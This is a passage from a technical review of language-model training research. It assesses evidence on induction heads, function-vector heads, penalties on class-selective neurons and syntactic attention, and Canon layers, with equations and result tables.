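Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $a$ is the head's output. If inserting the average raises the probability of "Cairo" from 2% to 9%, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the heads with the highest induction scores lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. This seemed to support the older view that induction heads drive few-shot learning, but the effect largely disappeared when they spared the strongest function-vector heads. In most models, those heads also ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and this correlation accounts for most of the original effect.

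In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same division in models built to a 3-billion-parameter design. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, and induction heads mattered more for the in-context learning score. They also compared an ordinary model with two that had altered architectures. One began with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them, and the other ran a block of eight layers twice. Removing many induction heads harmed few-shot performance more in both altered models than in the ordinary one, although function-vector heads remained more important in all three. How much a model relies on induction for few-shot tasks therefore depends partly on its architecture.

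Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why many function-vector heads first behave like induction heads:

- Induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism, which later replaces it. The main difficulty is that some function-vector heads never have high induction scores.
- Function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more jobs. This fits poorly with the finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does great damage.

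They prefer the first explanation and suggest testing it by removing induction heads during training. HAPAX comes close to that test. Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and removing them hurt performance on abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did. So function-vector heads can develop without the usual burst of strong induction heads.

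That leaves a weaker version of the first explanation. Function-vector heads may often start as induction heads without needing to, or the weak prefix matching that remains in HAPAX models may be enough. Researchers could trace each function-vector head in a HAPAX model back through training to see whether it passed through an induction stage.

HAPAX also shows that a model can rely on a component more heavily than in-context learning requires. In the ordinary model, Şahin and colleagues found that removing just the two strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy almost to zero. The same ablation did less damage in the HAPAX model. An experimenter who tested only the ordinary model might have concluded that in-context learning requires those heads, but a model trained with a different objective depended on them less.

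### Why induction heads appear so suddenly

The burst looks like a turning point in training because so much changes at once. Singh and colleagues investigated why it is sudden by using clamping, which supplies part of the circuit ready-made throughout training.

Their image-matching network first learned to guess between the two labels it had been shown, which gave 50% accuracy. It stayed there for a long time before improving abruptly. By clamping different combinations of steps, Singh and colleagues isolated three parts of the circuit:

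1. The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
2. The induction head matches its query to the right key.
3. The induction head copies the label it finds to the output.

The matching part and the copying part each improved fairly smoothly when the other two parts were clamped, without the long wait and abrupt drop in loss. Earlier explanations of the jump concentrated on matching, with little about copying.

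A simplified version of their mathematical model explains why parts that learn smoothly can produce a jump together. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose the circuit's output is their product, which should equal 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

The second equation gives the rate at which gradient descent increases $a$. If all three strengths start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. If the experimenter clamps $b$ and $c$ at 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times faster. Without clamping, strengthening one part helps little while the other two are weak, so all three improve slowly at first and then speed one another up.

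The suddenness of the burst is therefore not evidence that the model has acquired a general ability to learn from context. A circuit whose parts multiply together would produce a similar jump even if it only copied tokens. Clamping in this task cannot show whether other abilities depend on the circuit, because every example required induction. It would be useful to clamp the same parts in a language model and see whether abstractive few-shot learning develops earlier.

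### Strengthening induction with extra practice

Sabry and Belz developed Bi-Induct to promote induction by adding snippets of repeated random tokens to natural text. In a second version, the tokens repeat in reverse order, and a third version mixes both kinds of snippet. At the start of training, each natural passage had a 50% chance of being preceded by a snippet, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation, so those trained with snippets saw less natural text.

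Few-shot scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. At 0.5 billion parameters, the average was 23.9 with forward snippets and 23.6 with natural text alone. At 0.13 billion, the best snippet model scored 22.5 and the natural-text model 22.7.

Sabry and Belz describe the increase in induction activity as reliable, but their measurements support this only for the two smaller model sizes. At those sizes, clear induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the snippet models than in the natural-text models. At a billion parameters, the natural-text model instead had the earlier and higher induction peaks, and 12 of its selected heads showed some induction, compared with six in the forward-snippet model. The evidence that more induction need not improve few-shot learning therefore comes mainly from the two smaller sizes.

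The snippets also worsened perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on held-out natural text at every model size. With forward snippets, it was 25.8 instead of 21.8 in the smallest models and 14.9 instead of 14.1 in the largest. In the causal diagram, this negative side effect could have cancelled out a small positive effect through induction.

Sabry and Belz distinguish between eliciting induction, which shows up in the heads' attention patterns and copying behaviour, and making the model's performance depend on it. To measure this dependence, they removed the strongest induction heads in each layer, then separately removed the same number of random heads. Each cell below gives the percentage change in few-shot score on simple-function tasks, first for removing induction heads and then for removing random heads.

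| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With forward snippets | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With reversed snippets | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With mixed snippets | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

At every size, removing induction heads hurt the model trained on natural text most. But the measurements are noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its score by 17%. The ranking also depends on whether one subtracts the effect of the control, removing random heads. At 0.5 billion parameters, doing so leaves a fall of 14.1 points for forward snippets and 10.4 for natural text.

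A smaller drop could also mean that induction is spread across more heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that early training on copying leaves the model with several redundant induction heads. If so, others could compensate when the strongest are removed, and the model might depend heavily on induction without depending on any particular head. Removing more and more induction heads until the model could no longer copy would better test whether in-context learning depends on induction.

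The distinction is more reliable than this ablation because other experiments also support it. Kapl and colleagues built a model by running a block of layers twice. Its prefix-matching scores ended close to the ordinary model's, but removing many induction heads damaged it more than the ordinary model. In the HAPAX model, most of the top prefix-matching heads worked against copying. A head's attention pattern can therefore be a poor guide to how much a model uses the head and what it uses the head for.

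### The version of the claim that survives

Induction heads were originally proposed as a mechanism that might explain most in-context learning. There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that they let transformers copy and continue exact patterns from their input, and that learning to do this causes the sudden rise in the in-context learning score. Giving a one-layer model what it lacked to form induction heads produced the rise, and removing the incentive to copy eliminated it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* reports that ablating induction heads in trained models can reduce the prediction of repeating sequences to chance. Few-shot tasks with the answer in the prompt probably depend on induction too, although HAPAX's penalty on repetition may exaggerate how much.

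Abstractive few-shot learning does not require a burst of induction heads to come first. It is also doubtful that induction heads explain how larger trained models do these tasks, since those models rely mainly on function-vector heads. Function-vector heads may still need a little prefix matching to get started, since no experiment has ruled this out by training a capable language model without any. Freezing a model's attention patterns would rule out induction heads completely, but it would also remove every other mechanism that chooses where to attend based on the input.

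## What happens when training is penalised for forming an interpretable structure?

HAPAX suppressed induction heads indirectly, by removing the reward for copying. Researchers can also suppress a structure directly, by measuring it during training and adding a penalty for it to the loss. Two early experiments did this to structures that people find easy to interpret. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalised neurons in image classifiers for responding mainly to one class, and accuracy barely fell or even improved. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) penalised attention between grammatically linked words in a language model, and the model became worse at grammar.

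### Neurons that respond to one class

Some neurons in an image classifier respond much more strongly to one class, such as dogs, than to the rest. The network might use these neurons to recognise dogs. Before 2020, researchers had mostly tested this idea by ablating single neurons, and their results conflicted. In one study that Leavitt and Morcos describe, ablating a class-selective neuron lowered accuracy on some classes, but accuracy on others often rose enough to hide the loss.

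Leavitt and Morcos argued that single-neuron ablation could not settle the question. Besides missing redundant neurons, it cannot show whether selective neurons benefit the network or whether the network had to learn them. So they changed how selective the neurons became during training. They measured this with a selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max} + \epsilon}$$

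Here $\mu_{max}$ is a unit's average activation on the class it responds to most, $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activation on all other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has an index of about 4/8 = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The training loss was

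$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where $y_c$ is the true label and $\hat{y}_c$ the predicted probability for class $c$. The second term contains $\mu_{SI}$, the index averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos exempted the output layer, whose units must each respond to one class. They trained 20 networks with different seeds at every setting.

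In ResNet18, a convolutional network, trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a penalty of $\alpha = -1$ raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60% and lowered the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22. At an index of 0.35, a unit responds about 2.1 times as strongly to the class that activates it most as to the others, and at 0.22 about 1.6 times. Accuracy was still no worse than normal at an index of 0.12, but it declined once the index fell below about 0.10. ResNet20, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, did not improve, but its selectivity could fall by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a 2% drop in accuracy. VGG16 lost about 1% in accuracy when its selectivity fell tenfold.

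Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward lowered it, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy was about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether two side effects could explain the loss in ResNet20. The reward had produced many dead units, which never respond and so never learn, but an activation function that prevented dead units did not restore accuracy. Units could also have become more selective by responding to very few images. But at $\alpha = 0.7$, where accuracy had already fallen by 5%, most units still responded to over 80% of images.

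The improvement in ResNet18 is good evidence that the network normally learns more selectivity than it needs, but weaker evidence that selectivity itself is harmful, because many regularizers improve accuracy just by reducing overfitting. Selectivity may also be less harmful when it arises in other ways. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes a method that changed which solution training reached in small models. When few features were present in each input, each neuron came to represent fewer features, with no loss of performance. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposed the opposite approach of detecting and inhibiting single-feature neurons during training.

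### Did the selectivity only move elsewhere?

A network could lower its index without changing anything important. Suppose one unit outputs 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and another does the reverse, so both have an index of 1. The network could replace them with a unit that outputs their sum, which is 1 for either animal, and a unit that outputs the first minus the second, plus 5, which is 6 for cats and 4 for dogs. The indices are now 0 and 0.2, but the next layer can still recover the original cat unit's output by adding the two new outputs, subtracting 5 and halving the result.

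Leavitt and Morcos checked in two ways whether the penalty had only mixed the units. The first used canonical correlation analysis, which measures the distance between two layers while ignoring any reversible linear mixing of their units. If it had, a low-selectivity network should have been about as far from an ordinary network as from another low-selectivity network with a different seed. The low-selectivity network was farther from the ordinary network at every penalty strength in ResNet20, and at all but the weakest in ResNet18.

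The second, more direct check was to search each layer for the rotation of its units that gave the highest possible selectivity index. In all but the last two convolutional layers, this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not just moved to other directions. In those two layers the maximum hardly changed, so some selectivity may have moved. The low-selectivity networks could still tell the classes apart, so they must have represented them with patterns spread over many units.

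Such checks matter because networks do find ways around a penalty, as Şahin and colleagues found with prefix matching.

### A penalty on syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Linguists describe a sentence's structure by linking each word to the word it modifies, called its parent. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests" and the parent of "nests" is "builds". During ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in particular kinds of link. For example, one may connect adjectives to nouns, and another verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure, and measure it by taking the best head for each kind of link and counting how often its strongest attention connects a word to its parent.

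This measure jumps during a brief window of training, as the loss drops steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, accuracy rises on BLiMP, a grammar test made of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The model should give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability. For example, "These patients do respect themselves" should get a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "himself". Guessing would score 0.5.

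To test whether the attention structure causes the grammatical ability, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$$\gamma(x_i, x_j) = \max_{h,l} A^{(h,l)}_{ij} + \max_{h,l} A^{(h,l)}_{ji}$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on hidden words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words whose parent is $x_i$, and $A^{(h,l)}_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. For suppression, $\lambda$ was 0.001. Despite the small coefficient, the penalty can raise the loss by up to about 1, because an input of 512 tokens can contain about 500 links, each with a $\gamma$ of up to 2.

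The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 and 300,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model before testing it.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 | GLUE, 100,000 | BLiMP, 100,000 | Loss, 300,000 | GLUE, 300,000 | BLiMP, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
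| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

### Was syntactic attention necessary?

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical abilities to develop. The table shows that the penalty's damage was fairly specific to grammar, not a general decline. At 100,000 steps, the promoted model had a higher loss and a lower GLUE score than the suppressed model, yet it scored 0.07 higher on grammar. By 300,000 steps, the suppressed model had almost caught up with the ordinary one on GLUE but was still well behind on BLiMP.

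It is harder to tell whether the damage came from losing specialised heads or from losing access to the words those heads attend to. To choose between "bark" and "barks" after "the dogs", a model needs information from "dogs", which only attention can provide. The penalty discourages strong attention between linked words in every head, specialised or not. The model can still combine weak attention from many heads. Since $\gamma$ takes the maximum over heads, nine heads with an attention weight of 0.1 each incur a ninth of the penalty for one head with a weight of 0.9. But these weak connections may be harder to learn or carry a noisier signal. A cleaner test would allow attention between linked words and penalise only heads whose attention consistently followed one kind of link.

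Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may have affected some other factor closely tied to syntactic attention. They reply that the penalty targets syntax as narrowly as possible, and that when they shifted the timing of the rise in syntactic attention, the improvement in grammar still followed it. This timing supports a link between the two, but it cannot show whether specialisation or access to linked words explains the improvement, because both change at the same moment.

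The effect is also too small to justify the word "necessary". At 100,000 steps, the suppressed model scored 0.17 above chance and the ordinary model 0.24, so about 70% of the ability remained. At 300,000 steps about half remained, though standard errors of 0.05 on both scores make that figure uncertain. Chen and colleagues say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

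Promoting syntactic attention did not improve grammar at 100,000 steps, and at 300,000 steps the promoted model led the ordinary model by only 0.02, less than the ordinary model's standard error. Syntactic attention also did not predict grammar scores across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Both results would make sense if a model needed a certain amount of syntactic attention and gained nothing from more. Chen and colleagues suggest such a threshold because grammar in the promoted model began to improve before syntactic attention had finished rising. Alternatively, promotion may have helped grammar directly but also done general damage that cancelled the gain.

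Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied a similar penalty, at strengths of 0.001 and 0.01, to two-layer versions of GPT-2, which predicts text from left to right. BLiMP scores were highest without the penalty and lowest with the stronger one, so the harm to grammar isn't peculiar to BERT. Under the weaker penalty, syntactic attention rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. Under the stronger one, it hardly rose at all. Both models finished with very little syntactic attention, yet the more heavily penalised one was worse at grammar. This suggests that part of the harm was a side effect of the penalty, though the brief early rise in syntactic attention may instead have had a lasting benefit.

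### Side products and vestigial structures

The BERT experiment also gave researchers a reason to study how models develop. A structure in a trained network may be a by-product of training that was never useful. Evolutionary biologists call such traits spandrels, and the human chin may be one. The structure may instead be vestigial, like the tailbone, which was once useful but no longer is. Researchers who observe only the finished network can't distinguish either case from a working mechanism.

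Ablation may also be misleading. Chen and colleagues note that later components may have learned to cancel a vestigial structure's output, so removing the structure can disrupt those components even though it doesn't help the model. The missing correlation across seeds gives them another reason for doubt about syntactic attention in particular. They argue that showing that learning depends on a structure requires tracking the structure throughout training and intervening on it during training.

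In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analysed a simplified attention layer whose heads had to find the one informative token in a sequence. With little data and weak regularization, the heads differed only because they had fitted chance patterns in the training set. The heads aligned with real features of the data, and predictions improved, only when the dataset was large enough. Different attention patterns can therefore be a side product of training, and do not by themselves show that heads have specialised in anything useful.

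Catteau and colleagues also trained small BERT models on datasets of different sizes, with five runs at each size, and found that syntactic heads appear abruptly over a narrow range of dataset sizes. They did not suppress the heads, but their setup would allow a good control for the syntactic penalty. When a dataset is too small for syntactic heads to form, the penalty has none to suppress, so any harm it did would be a side effect.

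*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tested four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. For example, after "The flower by the bed is", the word "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. The researchers forced all four heads to attend from the verb only to the wrong noun, here "bed". They scored the model's preference on a scale where 0 means it matched a sentence with only the wrong noun and 1 means it matched a sentence with only the right one. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the right noun as the subject.

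The same intervention on four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of simulations, which is weak evidence that the syntactic heads are special. On a second measure, based on all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject is available elsewhere in the network, or that the heads are left over from an earlier stage of training when they mattered more. Timkey and Linzen could not check the second explanation because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints are not public.

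Other trained models may rely more on such heads. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying three heads in a billion-parameter Pythia model improved or maintained its accuracy on BLiMP sentences in which a word fills a gap later in the sentence, as "what" does in "what did she buy". This shows that the heads can influence grammatical choices, but not that the model needs them.

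Forming a structure can also affect what the model learns afterwards. Early in training, language models get better at predicting how long people take to read each word, and then they often get worse. Aoyama and Wilcox found that this decline usually begins at about the time that specialised attention heads form. They ablated heads one at a time in five models and found no link between a head's specialisation and its effect on the fit to reading times that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But penalising syntactic attention throughout training tended to leave models with a better fit. They conclude that forming the heads changes the course of later training, and that this later training worsens the fit. The evidence is limited because the penalised models had only two layers and the fit still declined in many of them. If they are right, though, ablating the heads after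 training could not undo the effect.

### When suppression does harm

If a structure is useful only for a while, the timing of the penalty should matter. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* showed that a strong penalty on class-selective neurons does lasting harm if it applies from the start of training but not if it begins later. Leavitt, Morcos and three colleagues ran the experiment on a larger network, ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, and penalised only the early and middle layers. A penalty that began after just one epoch did almost no harm. When the researchers lifted an early penalty after a few epochs, the network recovered, but this took more than 20 epochs.

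They conclude that a network needs class-selective neurons early in training but no longer needs them once it is trained. They speculate that the network behaves almost linearly at first, so its later layers can use class-selective neurons in earlier layers as a crude shortcut. Ablation partly supports this account. Removing the most selective neurons did more damage in the first epochs than later, but at every stage it did less damage than removing random neurons.

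The results support the word "essential" only for strong suppression of selectivity. Penalising selectivity from the start made no clear difference at $\alpha = -1$, the setting that worked best for ResNet18. The harm appeared at $-5$ and was large at $-10$ and $-20$. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs did not help, and raising or lowering it temporarily made the network predict some classes too often. The experiments don't rule out that a strong penalty simply does general damage at this stage.

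In BERT, however, suppressing syntactic attention for the first 3,000 steps and then lifting the penalty made the structure form sooner and more strongly than usual. At 100,000 steps, the loss was 1.75, compared with 1.77 for the ordinary model. Chen and colleagues chose this release time from several because it gave the lowest loss at that step, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit. By 300,000 steps, the two losses were equal.

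Longer suppression did more harm. At around 6,000 steps, the loss of the suppressed model began to drop sharply as it learned what Chen and colleagues call an alternative strategy. They think this strategy relies on the general content of distant words, because the model first improved at predicting hidden words from long stretches of text and attended less to nearby words. Models released from suppression during this transition did worst. Models released well after it did somewhat better, but they never showed the sudden rise in syntactic attention.

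This resembles a critical period, a stage at which a network must learn something or struggle to learn it later. But the ordinary model formed its syntactic heads at 20,000 steps or later, and the worst time to lift the penalty came long before that. So the harm can't be explained just by the penalty being active when the heads normally form. The alternative strategy may have left less to gain from syntactic attention, or the sudden change of loss may have disrupted learning at an unstable moment.

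### Why one structure was easier to do without

The penalty on class selectivity affects how a network encodes information, while the penalty on syntactic attention affects how information moves between words. The next layer can decode a class from a pattern over many units about as easily as from a single unit, so a network can lose its selective neurons without losing information about the image. A model without syntactic attention has to move information between words in some other way, and the alternatives seem to work less well for grammar.

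How easily a network can do without a structure also depends on how complex its neurons are. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) examines a different kind of selectivity, in networks whose neurons receive sound through separate frequency channels. Limiting each neuron to a suitable band of frequencies helped networks of simple neurons most, while networks of more complex neurons could compensate without this restriction.

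The experiments also used different tests. Leavitt and Morcos measured overall accuracy, whereas the clearest harm in BERT was on a test of grammar. GLUE scores alone would have made syntactic attention look almost as dispensable as class selectivity after 300,000 steps. Class selectivity was dispensable only in part of the network. The penalty never applied to the output layer, and throughout training, ablating selective neurons in the last group of layers in ResNet-50 did more damage than ablating random ones.

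The contrast might shrink if researchers tested both structures at the same stages of training. Penalising class selectivity after the first epoch did almost no harm, which showed that the network no longer needed it. The BERT experiment applied its temporary penalties only at the start of training. Letting syntactic heads form and then suppressing them for the rest of training would show whether BERT still needs them or needed them only to learn grammar.

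## Does mixing neighbouring tokens help for the reason proposed?

The penalties on class selectivity and syntactic attention made a structure harder to form. Canon layers do the opposite by giving a model ready-made access to the last few tokens at many points in its computation. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu introduced them in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* and tested them in models with up to 8 billion parameters in Part 4.2. There is good evidence that they help with much more than recalling which token followed which, but it is harder to establish why they help.

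### What a Canon layer adds

A Canon layer takes the vectors $h_t$ at some stage of the network and adds to each one a weighted sum of itself and the three before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k \odot h_{t-k}$$

The model learns the weight vectors $w_0$ to $w_3$ and uses the same ones at every position. The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, so each coordinate has its own four weights. Canon layers are named after the musical canon, in which voices repeat a melody at fixed delays. A Canon layer can go at four points in each transformer block, which consists of an attention layer and the MLP after it.

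| Point | Vectors that the Canon layer mixes |
|---|---|
| A | The input to attention |
| B | The queries, keys and values |
| C | The input to the MLP |
| D | The MLP's intermediate values, before its activation function |

Smeared keys blend each key with the previous token's key, which is roughly what a Canon layer at point B would do if it acted only on the keys and used only $w_1$. A full Canon layer reaches back three tokens, and at points C and D it gives the MLP information about neighbouring tokens without using attention. In transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, Canon layers at all four points add at most 0.15% to the parameter count.

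A small copying test in Part 4.1 suggests that a Canon layer can replace a previous-token head. Models received 500 tokens in random order and had to repeat them. A two-layer transformer and a one-layer transformer with Canon layers could both do this with vectors of 16 numbers, while an ordinary one-layer transformer needed 128. But the copy always follows the original at the same distance, so a model could also solve this task by position, without matching tokens.

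### Deeper reasoning from a local change

Allen-Zhu trained small models from scratch on five artificial tasks, each meant to isolate one ability. In the task for reasoning depth, the model is given the links of a cycle in scrambled order, such as C→D, A→B, D→A, B→C, and has to name the item $k$ steps after a given one. In this example, C is two steps after A. The model must answer without writing down the steps in between.

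In one version of this task, ordinary transformers trained on questions of up to eight steps were almost always wrong at four steps, while transformers with Canon layers got more than half right at eight. In a harder version, each item's name was five to seven tokens long, so a linked pair spanned 10 to 14 tokens, far more than the four that a Canon layer covers. Ordinary transformers failed completely, while those with Canon layers were highly accurate even at 16 steps. Allen-Zhu describes the overall gain in reasoning depth as 200–400%, meaning that the new depth was two to four times the old one.

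Canon layers also helped with the other abilities, though by less.

| Ability | Task | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning breadth | List everything an item depends on, directly or indirectly | Problems about 30% larger |
| Knowledge capacity | Memorise invented biographies | 10–15% more information stored |
| Knowledge manipulation | Evaluate nested arithmetic expressions | Expressions about 30% longer |
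| Hierarchical structure | Generate sentences from an artificial grammar | Measurable, but the hardest grammar remained difficult |

For each task, all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the scores measure how quickly a model learns a skill. Allen-Zhu expects that ordinary transformers could reach similar accuracy on the 16-step questions with enough training.

The exact weights of a Canon layer matter little. Allen-Zhu also drew them at random and never trained them, and these models still clearly outperformed ordinary transformers. But the weights do need to differ between coordinates. Using 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three earlier tokens in every coordinate could make a model worse, probably because it is then harder for later layers to separate the tokens' contributions.

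### Canon layers in the first block only

The simplest explanation, which is also the one behind smeared keys, is that one attention layer can perform recall that would otherwise take two if each position already holds a record of the tokens just before it. That record stays in the residual stream, so later layers can use it for every further step of reasoning. If this is right, Canon layers save about one attention layer in total, and placing them in only the first block should provide nearly all the benefit.

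Allen-Zhu tested this by training models with Canon layers only in the first block, at all four points. These models recovered only a small fraction of the gain and fell furthest short on the 16-step task.

The learning curves are weaker evidence. In some settings, models learned one-step questions equally fast with and without Canon layers, but learned questions with two or more steps much faster with them. Allen-Zhu takes this as a sign that easier recall is not the main benefit. But an eight-layer model has more layers than it needs for a one-step question, so saving one would make little difference.

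The first-block test also doesn't show whether the first block matters more than any other. In a 12-layer model, the first block contains only a twelfth of the Canon layers, and any other single block might recover just as little. Training a model with Canon layers everywhere except the first block would help answer this.

### Learning easy steps before hard ones

Allen-Zhu's own explanation concerns how the model learns, not what the finished model can compute. Models learn to take one step of the cycle task, then two, then three. A model that has learned to take three steps may discard information that a fourth would need, such as which item the question named. Its lower layers then have to change again for it to learn the fourth step. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li called this backward feature correction in earlier work on simpler networks. It would explain why freezing a trained network and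 adding new layers on top tends to fail, even when the enlarged network could represent the answer.

In a language model, the missing information may belong at an earlier token as well as in a lower layer. The training signal therefore has to travel back through the text. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to a Canon layer's output $h'_t$. Differentiating the formula for $h'_t$ gives the gradient that reaches its input:

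$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} = (1 + w_0)\odot g_t + w_1 \odot g_{t+1} + w_2 \odot g_{t+2} + w_3 \odot g_{t+3}$$

An error at one token thus leads directly to corrections at the three tokens before it. Attention can also carry corrections to earlier tokens, but only after the model has learned where to attend. Canon layers in every block let corrections reach lower layers and earlier tokens from the start of training. This explanation fits the first-block result. It also fits the success of random weights, since corrections can pass through the Canon layers whatever values the weights have.

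Both results fit another explanation equally well. Each layer of the finished model might need to mix neighbouring tokens again, because each layer adds new information to share. Some evidence in Part 4.1 supports this explanation. Most transformers use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Transformers without any position encoding scored close to zero on the artificial tasks, but adding Canon layers made them about as good as transformers with both RoPE and Canon layers. Allen-Zhu infers that Canon layers take over much of the work of locating nearby tokens and have to do it in every block. That would help the finished model directly, whether or not it also helped the model learn.

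No experiment in Part 4.1 measures backward feature correction in these models. A direct test would compute $h'_t$ as usual but delete the $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ terms from the gradient. Each layer would still receive information about neighbouring tokens, but Canon layers could no longer pass corrections back to those tokens. If the gain in reasoning depth remained, corrections passed through Canon layers could not be the reason for it.

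### Sixty-four large training runs

For Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models on one to two trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Sixteen of the runs compare Llama, a standard transformer design, with a version that has Canon layers at all four points. The last column below shows how much earlier in training the Canon version first reached Llama's final MMLU score.

| Parameters and training tokens | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, Canon | Gain | Tokens saved |
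|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 44.5 | 47.0 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 45.5 | 46.8 | 1.3 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 53.2 | 56.1 | 2.9 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 60.6 | 62.4 | 1.8 | 28% |

MMLU scores move by 2–3 points between checkpoints, so a checkpoint with an unusually high score could exaggerate the saving. Smoothing the 8-billion-parameter curve changed the saving little, giving values from 25.5% to 28.1%. The saving in time is smaller because Canon layers take time to compute. Allen-Zhu estimates that training would take about 20% less time with a simple implementation that slowed each step by about 13%.

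Each 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly \$100,000, so Allen-Zhu trained each model at two or three learning rates instead of repeating runs with different seeds. Varying the learning rate guards against a badly tuned baseline but measures chance variation only indirectly. The Canon version had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks in all eight comparisons at matching learning rates. If Canon made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 256. However, comparisons at the same size and token budget share a seed and data. If the eight comparisons counted as only four independent results, the probability would be 1 in 16.

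Chance variation had hidden the benefit at a smaller scale. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu trained a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Benchmark scores commonly varied by 2–4%, and by up to 9% on one retrieval test. They still varied widely with the data order fixed and only the starting weights changed. In the larger runs, Canon raised the 13-benchmark average by just 0.8 to 1.5 points. Those runs used more tokens and better data, so it is unclear which made the gain visible.

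Perplexity is less noisy than benchmark accuracy and can reveal smaller effects. In *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) trained models with almost 1.9 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The model with a convolution at point B had a perplexity of 11.44, compared with 11.67 for a transformer of nearly the same size. In models with 300 million parameters, the convolution lowered perplexity by 0.46 without QK-norm, a method that controls the size of queries and keys, but by only 0.13 with it. Part of the benefit may therefore come from steadier attention rather than from information about neighbouring tokens. This cannot explain all the gains in Part 4.2, where the models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters used QK-norm whether or not they had Canon.

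Sieberling and colleagues also tested convolutions whose weights depend on the current token. A version that covered only the current token, and so mixed nothing, lowered perplexity from 19.12 to 18.42. Widening it to four tokens lowered perplexity further, to 18.10. So more than two thirds of the improvement did not come from mixing neighbouring tokens. The same argument does not apply to Canon layers, whose weights do not depend on the input. A Canon layer that covered only one token would just rescale each coordinate, which the model's existing matrices can do.

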